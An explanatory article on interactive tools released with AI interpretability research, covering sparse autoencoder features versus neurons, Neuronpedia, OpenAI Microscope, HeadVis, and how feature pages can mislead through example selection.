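# Interactive tools released with AI interpretability papers

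## What these tools are and what they show

AI interpretability research studies which parts inside a neural network respond to which inputs, and how those parts combine to produce an output. Many papers in the field come with an interactive tool, a web page or online service where readers choose what to inspect inside a model. A reader might pick one part of a language model and see the sentences that activate it most strongly, or type a sentence and see which parts become active. Researchers sometimes release a tool without a paper.

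Researchers build these tools because a paper has room for only a few examples, while a model has a great many parts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic. They split the activity of one layer into 4,096 features, which ideally stand for one concept each, and analysed four of them at length: Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters). They admit that they "cherry-picked" these four for being easy to analyse. Even if their descriptions of the four are exactly right, a reader learns little from them about the other 4,092. The full set is less tidy. On 100 million examples, 168 features were never active, and another 292 were active less than once in a million. Bricken and colleagues therefore put every feature online and invited doubtful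 readers to sort the list at random.

Later sets of features are much larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, deals with sets of millions, too many for people to go through by hand. Even an overview of a large set requires a tool. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) drew a searchable map of 16,384 features from one of Google's Gemma models. It showed that a large share of them concern programming and code, which readers could not have learned from a handful of printed examples.

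### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes on a new list. These numbers are called activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. The image classifier InceptionV1, which early tools used heavily, has about ten layers with hundreds of neurons each, and one neuron might respond to a dog's ear, as Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces one activation per token. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 of these neurons. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for many research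 groups, has pages for 8.6 million neurons in ten models, according to its *Introduction*.

The simplest way to read a network is to collect the inputs that most activate a neuron and look for what they have in common. The common feature is sometimes clear, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

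The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts. Korean text and web requests rarely occur together, so one neuron can help represent both without much confusion.

### Features and the sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, then researchers should look for the combinations. A feature is such a combination, or more exactly a direction in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the sum like this:

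x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

- x is the list of activations that the layer produces at one token, here 512 numbers.
- b is a fixed list of the same length, a baseline that is the same for every input.
- dᵢ is the direction of feature i. It is also a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, scaled to have length 1, and it does not change with the input.
- fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, a single number that is zero or positive. It measures how strongly the feature is present at this token.
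- Σ means that one adds up the terms for all features in the dictionary. For any one token nearly all the fᵢ(x) are zero, so only a few terms remain.

A toy example shows what the rewriting achieves. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dictionary has three features: Arabic script with direction d₁ = (1, 0), DNA with d₂ = (0, 1), and base64 with d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the baseline b be (0.5, 0.2). Three texts then give these activations:

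| Text | f₁ (Arabic) | f₂ (DNA) | f₃ (base64) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| DNA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| base64 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

For the base64 text, for instance, neuron 1's activation is 0.5 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.5 and neuron 2's is 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.2. Neuron 1 has the same activation on Arabic and base64, and neuron 2 has the same activation on DNA and base64. Both neurons are polysemantic. The three feature columns separate the texts cleanly.

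The activations (3.5, 4.2) also equal b + 3d₁ + 4d₂, which would mean the text is Arabic and DNA at once. The equation alone can't rule this out. Training penalises the sum of the feature activations, which is 5 for the base64 reading and 3 + 4 = 7 for the mixed one, so it favours base64. This relies on the assumption that concepts are sparse, which can be wrong. A text that really did mix Arabic and DNA at these strengths would show up as base64.

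The SAE does not search through possible readings each time. Its first half, the encoder, computes all the feature activations in one pass:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The encoder subtracts the baseline b, multiplies the result by a table of learned weights Wₑ, adds a learned offset bₑ for each feature, and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). In the toy example, the base64 feature could have the weights 5/3 and 5/4 and the offset −5. On the base64 text, x − b is (3, 4), so the encoder gives 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. It gives 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 on the Arabic text and 0 + 5 − 5 = 0 on the DNA text. The second half, the decoder, holds the directions dᵢ and computes the sum. Bricken and colleagues trained both halves together on 8 billion samples of activations to match the rebuilt activations to the originals as closely as possible while keeping the penalty low. Their dictionaries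 ranged from 512 features to 131,072, which is 256 for every neuron.

The formula uses ≈ because the SAE never reconstructs real activations exactly, and a feature browser has no page for the part it misses. Bricken and colleagues measured this gap by its effect on the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse. Replacing the MLP activations with the output of the 4,096-feature SAE raised the loss 21% as much as deleting them did. With the largest dictionary, the figure fell to 5.5%. They warn against reading too much into such percentages, since each further gain may take many more features.

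The features were rated clearer than the neurons when one author scored 162 of them without knowing which were which, using both strong and weak activations. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. This was one rater and a small sample, but tests with a language model as the rater also favored the features.

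Bricken and colleagues tested whether the features describe the model or only the text, since an SAE might find Arabic in any network that is fed Arabic. They trained an SAE on a version of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also set the Arabic feature to zero in the real model, which is called ablation, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. The SAE's training did not use the model's predictions, so this is better evidence than any list of matching examples.

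### The renewed case for neurons

Researchers again disagree about whether a tool needs features at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few current tools use neurons; most use SAE features, other directions in the activations, or separate models that describe activations in words. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model arrives at an output. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

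This result and the median score of 0 come from very different models and partly measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The rater in 2023 deliberately included weak activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept when one sees only the strongest examples. Cammarata grants that his figure depends on how weak an activation he counts. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It responds to unrelated inputs but has a single effect on the output. An existing machine-written description of when it activates does not mention John.

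Experiments can partly show how much weak activations matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large model to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They still count some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if a large model's neurons are quite readable, there may be a great many of them to read for each token.

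Neurons have a clear advantage for tool designers because they are parts of the model itself, with no second network to train and no reconstruction error. The case for features is strongest when a neuron's weaker activations mix several things and matter to the question being studied.

### Three levels of access

Whatever unit a tool shows, its readers can do only as much as the publisher gives them access to.

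- **Recorded results:** readers can look up what the researchers computed before publication, such as the texts on which a feature was most active.
- **Live runs of the model:** readers can enter their own text, or change a feature's strength, and see what happens.
- **Downloadable weights and data:** readers can repeat the analysis on their own computers and change any step of it.

Suppose a reader wonders whether a base64 feature also responds to hexadecimal, a notation that uses only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. A recorded tool shows this only if the saved examples happen to include hexadecimal strings. In a live tool, the reader can paste in a few strings and see whether the feature responds. With the weights and a dataset, the reader can test a million strings and report how often it responds. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that hexadecimal strings have a separate feature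 in its own small model.

Live tools add the most over recorded ones when the saved examples are all of one kind. *Announcing Neuronpedia* says the site runs models because the strongest examples can mislead, and testing a feature on new text is a crucial check on what a researcher believes about it. Neuronpedia offers all three levels. It has saved pages and live tests, and its *API and Exports* describes full downloads for some of its SAEs.

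The released tools may also be for different models from the one studied in the paper. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with their method, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. They released their code and trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they cannot rerun the audit because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

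### The tools from 2019 to 2026

In March 2019, OpenAI and Google researchers introduced the Activation Atlas, a map of what an image model's neurons represent together. OpenAI Microscope, a collection of neuron pages for eight image models, followed in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020). In May 2023, OpenAI published a viewer for the neurons of its language model GPT-2, with descriptions written by the newer GPT-4. Willison, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, called it a "fascinating interactive paper". Anthropic released its first feature browser with *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons and turned to SAEs in 2024. In June 2025 it announced Circuit Tracer, which lets the public make attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that contributed to one output. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual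 Stream*, dates the site's 2026 additions: the Assistant Axis, which tracks how far a model drifts from its assistant persona, in January; Natural Language Autoencoders in May; HeadVis, for attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens), in June; the Jacobian Lens, which shows concepts present in a model's activations at each token, in July; and the 8.6 million neuron pages on 9 November. The company Goodfire released its own neuron atlas a day later.

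## Choosing what readers will be able to check

A team planning an interactive tool does best to start with the claims in its paper, because readers need different access to test different claims. Suppose the paper reports that a certain neuron in an image model detects cars. It will probably also report that the neuron makes the model more likely to answer "car", that most neurons in the same layer are just as easy to describe, and that this one uses input from a wheel neuron and a window neuron in the previous layer. A reader who accepts the first claim may still doubt the others. The table sorts such claims into five kinds and gives the least access a reader needs to test each kind.

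| What the claim is about | Example | Least access that lets a reader test it |
|---|---|---|
| Which unit the paper means | "The car neuron" is number 447 in layer 4c of one particular model | Recorded results with a fixed link for each unit |
| When the unit is active | It responds to cars and to little else | Recorded results that include weak and random examples; a live tool for inputs outside the saved set |
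| What the unit causes | It makes the model more likely to answer "car" | A live tool that can ablate or steer the unit |
| How typical the unit is | Most neurons in the layer are as easy to describe | Recorded results for every unit, so that readers can draw a random sample |
| How units combine | The car neuron relies on a wheel neuron and a window neuron | A live tool that can ablate one unit and show the activation of another, or else downloadable weights |

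Readers can check a claim about what is typical without a live model, but they need a page for every unit, including the dull and confusing ones. A hundred pages chosen by the team can't support such a claim, however carefully they are made. For a claim about causes, the publisher can run an ablation in advance and save the result, which shows readers what happened on the publisher's prompts. To check whether the effect depends on those prompts, readers would have to run the ablation on other prompts.

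With an open-weight model, a reader who knows how to program can run any of these tests without a tool. A tool is still useful because it reduces the effort, and few readers will spend an afternoon testing a claim they only mildly doubt.

### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI Microscope was the first systematic attempt to give every neuron its own page. It had pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine image models that interpretability researchers already studied often, including InceptionV1. The announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives the number of models as eight in its opening sentence and nine in a later paragraph.

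Its basic picture is the feature visualization, a synthetic image that strongly activates a neuron. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. Researchers usually add rules that make the image look more natural, which may affect how faithfully it shows what activates the neuron.

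Researchers could have made everything in Microscope themselves, since the models were public and so was Lucid, the software library that produced the pictures. But making pictures one neuron at a time is tedious, and OpenAI estimated that Microscope cut the time to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds. Picturing a network systematically can take hundreds of hours on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks, and Microscope saved other groups that computation. OpenAI credits the quick lookup with helping its researchers discover unexpected neurons, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail borders a smoother area.

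Every neuron also had its own link, which identified the model, layer and neuron number. Five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, so without a link, two researchers discussing "the car neuron in InceptionV1" could be looking at different neurons.

OpenAI's example of a claim that others should be able to check is that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237) from an earlier layer. The links identify the three neurons, and the pictures give a rough check on what activates each of them. If the picture for 4b:373 showed fur, it would immediately cast doubt on the claim. But the pictures show only what activates a neuron most, so a reader can't tell from them whether 4c:447 also responds weakly to buses, or whether 4b:373 responds to anything round.

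Whether the car neuron really combines the other two is harder to check. Cars have wheels and windows, so all three neurons would be active on most photographs of cars even if nothing connected them. Suppose that on one photograph the wheel neuron has an activation of 2, the window neuron 2, and another neuron, for car bodies, 4. The car neuron multiplies each of these activations by a weight and adds up the results. Two very different networks would then give it the same activation:

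| | Weight on wheels | Weight on windows | Weight on body | Car neuron | Car neuron after ablating wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Network B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Only network A fits OpenAI's claim. A reader can tell it apart from network B by looking up the weights, or by setting the wheel neuron to zero, which halves the car neuron's activation in A and has no effect on it in B. Both tests require the model itself, not just pictures of the three neurons. InceptionV1 is public, so a determined reader could run either one.

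Synthetic images might still help show what activates a neuron in a way that photographs can't. A program that optimises only for activation should draw wheels only if they raise the activation, whereas a photograph of a car includes them anyway. This is the main argument for feature visualization. If it is right, people who see synthetic images should understand a neuron better than people who see photographs.

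### Experiments on synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied channels of InceptionV1, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Participants saw reference images, either synthetic images or photographs, that activate one channel very strongly and very weakly. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activates the channel more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

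The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them than with synthetic images. In the first experiment, with ten people, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

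Borowski and colleagues argue that a test about photographs is appropriate, even if it favors photographs, because people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That seems right for most uses of a tool like Microscope. The choice of the two new photographs is a more serious limit, because one had a very high activation and the other a very low one. Telling a strong response from a middling one would be harder, so the reported accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to what a reader of neuron pages should expect.

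The next experiment came closer to the argument for synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered a square patch of it in one of two places. One placement lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which version activated the channel more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered. The study ran to more than 12,000 trials with 323 online workers and two of the authors. Each worker saw only one kind of reference image:

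| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Participants in the first row knew nothing about the channel and still scored 60%, presumably by guessing that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Nine reference images of any kind added only six to eight points. This gives tool designers a good reason not to rely on pictures when the paper makes a causal claim. If readers need to know what happens when part of an input disappears, the tool should let them remove that part.

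*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that one can build a network whose feature visualizations have nothing to do with how it handles ordinary photographs. A page of synthetic images from such a network would mislead even a careful reader.

The percentages above come from one model and one method of making the images, so other methods might do better. They still suggest some easy choices for a page, such as putting several photographs first. In the 2020 experiments, accuracy also rose when participants saw weakly activating images next to strongly activating ones, and three participants said the weak ones were important to their decisions. Hand-picked channels were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring about the examples in papers, at least for this model.

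### A page for every attention head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that extends the one-page-per-unit idea to attention heads. Heads are harder to display than neurons because a head has a number for each pair of tokens, which measures how much it attends from the later token to the earlier one. On a head's page, readers can move the cursor over a token in a saved text to see which earlier tokens the head attends to. The page also lists the tokens most often involved and gives several scores, including one that helps find induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B".

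Earlier research had studied one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku because it helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text. In the case studies, saved examples showed that the head also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The earlier paper could hardly have found this, since it looked only at texts where line width mattered. Saved examples from a broad dataset are a good way to find what such a narrow selection of texts misses.

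The interactive tools were less useful for finding the exact limits of a behaviour. The attention patterns and an analysis of the SAE-like features were both consistent with the head linking the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, strong attention stopped at 1986. Nothing on the page had suggested this limit, and finding it required running the model.

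Luger and colleagues needed live runs even to form a hypothesis about another head. Its top tokens were mostly places, people and teams, but the saved texts made little sense, so they typed in sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. They then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of these, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.

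That is a strong result for sentences of this form, but it doesn't establish that the head mainly does this. When the researchers went back to the saved texts with the pattern in mind, some examples were not about places, and others had places from one region with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated only part of the head's behaviour. Readers who saw only the 185 sentences would have thought the behaviour was simpler than it is, while those who saw only the saved texts would have missed the pattern. For claims about when a unit is active, a tool should ideally offer both.

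The public version of HeadVis doesn't let readers type in new text. That requires a server, and Anthropic left the feature out of the open-source release. Its hosted demo shows stored results for some of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Readers can look at those heads but can't repeat the test with the years or the one with Messi, and they can't download the model to run the tests themselves. For other models, they can use the code in Anthropic's *headvis*, a reference version that the company does not maintain. It includes the web page and a specification, but users have to write the parts that run the model.

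Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced Neuronpedia pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Even a small model has too many heads for readers to open them all. Qwen 3.5 0.8B, for example, has 192, with eight in each of its 24 layers. The site therefore has a finder that ranks heads by precomputed scores. In the *HeadVis* panel for Llama 3.3 70B, readers can choose one of four scores and see the eight heads that rank highest on it.

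A finder like this helps readers locate an induction head, but it is a poor way to judge how common clear heads are because it always returns extremes. To judge that, readers can draw a random sample from the heads' scores and saved texts, which Lin and Chanin have made available to download. Each head has a link with its model, layer and number, much as Microscope's neurons did, and authors can embed a head's page in their own article. All the data come from one text collection, a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, so a behaviour that is rare in the Pile may be missing from the pages even if it is common when people use the model.

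### The return of neuron pages

Neuronpedia has 8.6 million neuron pages, which would take more than 16 years to view at one a minute, day and night. Such a collection is useful only if single neurons are worth looking up, and for several years most researchers thought they were not.

Cammarata argues that the field drew this conclusion from a poor example. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and superposition seemed to explain why. He attributes the difficulty to the network's design instead. He reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the smallest networks should have responded to several unrelated things. He found that they responded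 to broader categories instead, such as cars in general, where a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

Cammarata's account of the original evidence for superposition gives a reason to be careful with claims that units combine. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the information until later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neurons read that combination. It was also the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw. The case therefore failed as evidence both of how these neurons combine and of what is typical, even though the researchers had full access to the model. Readers with a tool that covered every neuron and its connections could at least have asked where the other examples were.

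He adds that in language models, many neurons that look polysemantic started with one idea and expanded from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection may seem arbitrary to someone who sees only the fully trained neuron. But what counts as one idea is partly subjective, and this explanation is flexible enough to fit many odd cases. It would be better evidence to correctly predict, from the early stages of training, what a neuron will later detect.

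Some neurons' behavior looked messier than it was because of the tools used to study them. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated jobs. Often it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, but the tool didn't reveal this because it used only the text before each token. Designers can easily fix this by also showing the words after the highlighted token and the neuron's effect on the output.

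Shone and Dunlap make a similar case for looking at outputs, and they answer two further objections to neurons. The first is that layers may represent concepts differently, so readers would have to learn a new code for each layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. If so, a tool can use one method to translate neuron outputs into words throughout most of a model.

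The other objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, but they find that these neurons mostly represent related concepts. If a reader using a live tool ablates one neuron by setting it to zero and the model still gives the right answer, that neuron may well normally contribute to the answer, with others making up for its absence. A tool that can ablate only one neuron at a time will produce many such results, so letting readers select a group is worthwhile.

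There is also some evidence that the contents of a neuron page are enough to choose useful neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their top examples, machine-written descriptions and output effects. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. This test is stricter than asking whether a page looks convincing, because a neuron with a misleading page would have failed at the task.

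Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in one large model have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a neuron's page should include the most negative examples as well as the most positive. That model is a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. A neuron may look like a precise detector because it never received other kinds of tokens, so its page should also say which tokens it received.

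None of this makes it easy to check how neurons combine. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. A reader can't piece together an explanation from that many neuron pages, however clear each one is. Tracing a single output is more manageable because only some of those neurons matter for it. Arora and colleagues built an automated method that finds the neurons with a causal role in a particular output, so readers can start from a short list.

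## Building a page for each feature

A link to a feature opens its feature page, which should let readers judge what the feature responds to and how it affects the model's output. The publisher builds this page in several steps, and a poor choice at almost any of them can make it misleading even if it looks clear. Most current pages follow a design that Anthropic published in October 2023.

### Anthropic's browser and the code that copied it

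Bricken and colleagues released a browser that covers 90 dictionaries, and they suggest starting with A/1, the set of 4,096 features described earlier. Readers can look up a feature to see its example texts, its histogram and its effects on the output. They can also pick one of 25 texts to see every feature active on each token, or browse a map of the features in A/1 and in a smaller dictionary of 512.

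A tool that lists all the features active on one string shows which feature responds to each part of it, which is hard to see on pages for single features. On the page for A/1/2357, a base64 feature, the digits in a base64 string look like misses, but the list shows that another feature, A/1/2364, responds to them.

*SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) reproduced the design as an open Python library, sae_vis. It has the view by feature and a view by prompt, in which users enter their own text and see which features score highest on it. In a later version, hovering over a token also shows how much ablating the feature changes the probability of the correct token. In comments on the announcement (*SAE-VIS*), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the library had saved them from writing their own, and Neuronpedia reported using it extensively.

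*SAEDashboard*, which is derived from that library, makes pages in bulk. Its settings include the text dataset and the number of prompts, which determine what readers will see, and the number of features to process at a time, which affects only speed and memory.

### Choosing the texts

To make the pages, the publisher runs the model over a collection of texts, passes the model's activations through the SAE's encoder, and records each feature's activation at every token. The collection has to be large enough to include examples of rare features. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens. A typical Neuronpedia page for GPT-2 Small uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that is active on one token in a million would have about 100 examples in the larger collection and three in the smaller one. If a page has hardly any examples, the feature may be dead,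 or the collection may be too small.

A page built from short passages also can't show a feature that becomes active only several hundred tokens into a document. One Neuronpedia page, for example, describes an SAE with a context size of 1,024 tokens but takes its examples from passages of 128 tokens.

A list of top examples can also be repetitive. OSU NLP Group warns in *Module saev.visuals*, code for image models, that the same image can appear several times if several parts of it strongly activate the feature. A text that repeats a phrase can also appear several times. Bricken and colleagues took only ten tokens from each text, which limits the repetition, but copies of one legal notice in many documents could still take up much of a list.

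Any collection also contains some kinds of text unusually often. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for abbreviations of PLOS journals in citations, such as "pone" for *PLOS ONE*. They inferred that at least one token in 10,000 in their dataset, the Pile, is such an abbreviation, far more than in ordinary writing. Readers who didn't know this might attribute the feature to a quirk of the model rather than to the dataset.

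### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The choice of texts can even change what a neuron seems to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an example, neuron 221 in the last layer of Google's language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated it were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Each list looked consistent, so someone who saw only one would probably have been confident about what the neuron meant.

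To find out how common this was, they ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, two sets from Wikipedia, and the novels. For each sentence, they kept the last layer's 768 activations at a marker at the start of the sentence. They then picked random neurons and, for each one, collected the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most. They did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether it held top sentences or random ones.

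| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The top sentences for random directions had a pattern as often as those for real neurons, even though there was no reason to think these directions meant anything to the model. A clear pattern in a feature page's list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents a concept.

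Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each dataset covers such a narrow part of the language that a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Finally, people see patterns too readily. The annotators' averages ranged from about 0.5 to more than 1.5 patterns per direction.

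They also found some consistent meaning when they checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one dataset, this was true of 23–30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would give in all four.

The study used one activation per sentence, not one per token, and did not test SAE features, which may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests a simple check of where a feature's top examples come from. It studies neurons that predict particular next tokens, and argues that they probably avoid the illusion partly because the top prompts in each set come from at least two parts of the Pile. Two sources is a weak requirement, but a page can easily show the source of each example. If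 all the examples share one source, readers know to try the feature on other kinds of text.

### Examples from the whole range of activation

Even with a varied dataset, a list of top examples shows only a tiny part of what a feature does. Suppose that a feature's highest activation is 10, that it is active on 10,000 tokens, and that someone has checked which of these are in text about blogs:

| Activation | Tokens | In text about blogs |
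|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,000 | 20% |
| 2–4 | 1,500 | 50% |
| 4–6 | 400 | 80% |
| 6–8 | 80 | 100% |
| 8–10 | 20 | 100% |

Only 28% of the tokens on which the feature is active are in text about blogs, but a page with its top 20 examples would suggest that it is active only in such text.

A random sample of these tokens would be fairer, but most would come from the lowest activations, and readers might miss the pattern. Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Readers can scroll down from the strongest examples and see where the pattern breaks down, which they can't do on a page that goes straight from top examples to random text.

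Sampling each interval equally makes strong activations look more common than they are, so the page also needs an activation histogram, which shows how many tokens fall in each range. The histogram should leave out zeros, because a typical feature is inactive on more than 99% of tokens and the bar for zero would make the others too short to read. Some histograms have two peaks, which may mean that the feature responds to two kinds of text. The PLOS feature's histogram has two peaks, and the feature has a single clear meaning only in the larger one. Most pages also show the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, next to the histogram.

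Weak activations usually matter less than their number suggests. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is roughly proportional to its activation, so one can weight each token by its activation. In the example above, using the middle of each range, this weighting raises the share of text about blogs from 28% to 41% of the total. A good page would show that this is still less than half. In larger models, the link between activation and effect is less certain.

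The publisher also decides how much text to show around each highlighted token. Anthropic's browser shows four tokens on each side, which is enough to recognize DNA but often too few to tell whether a passage comes from, say, a fantasy game.

### Which words the feature promotes

So far the page describes only the feature's input. To show its effect on the output, most pages list the tokens that the feature makes more and less likely to come next. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. A feature's logit weights state how much one unit of its activation adds to each score. For their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues calculated them as

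wᵢ = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, and W_down converts neuron activations into the layer's output. π and L approximate the model's next step, normalization, by removing the average and rescaling. W_unembed then produces one score per token. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the paper shifts the weights to make each feature's median zero.

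The base64 feature from the earlier toy example has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If one combines the remaining steps into a pair of output weights for each token, the calculation might look like this:

| Next token | Output weights of the two neurons | Logit weight | Change in score at activation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qg | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 | +2.5 |
| the | 0.4 and −0.3 | 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0 | 0 |
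| theorem | −0.5 and 0 | −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 | −1.5 |

A rise of 2.5 makes "Qg", a plausible piece of base64, about 12 times as likely relative to "the" as it was before.

In a model with many layers, the usual method multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding table, which gives wᵢ = W_U dᵢ. This shortcut, called the logit lens, skips the layers in between. It takes little compute because it uses only the weights and no text.

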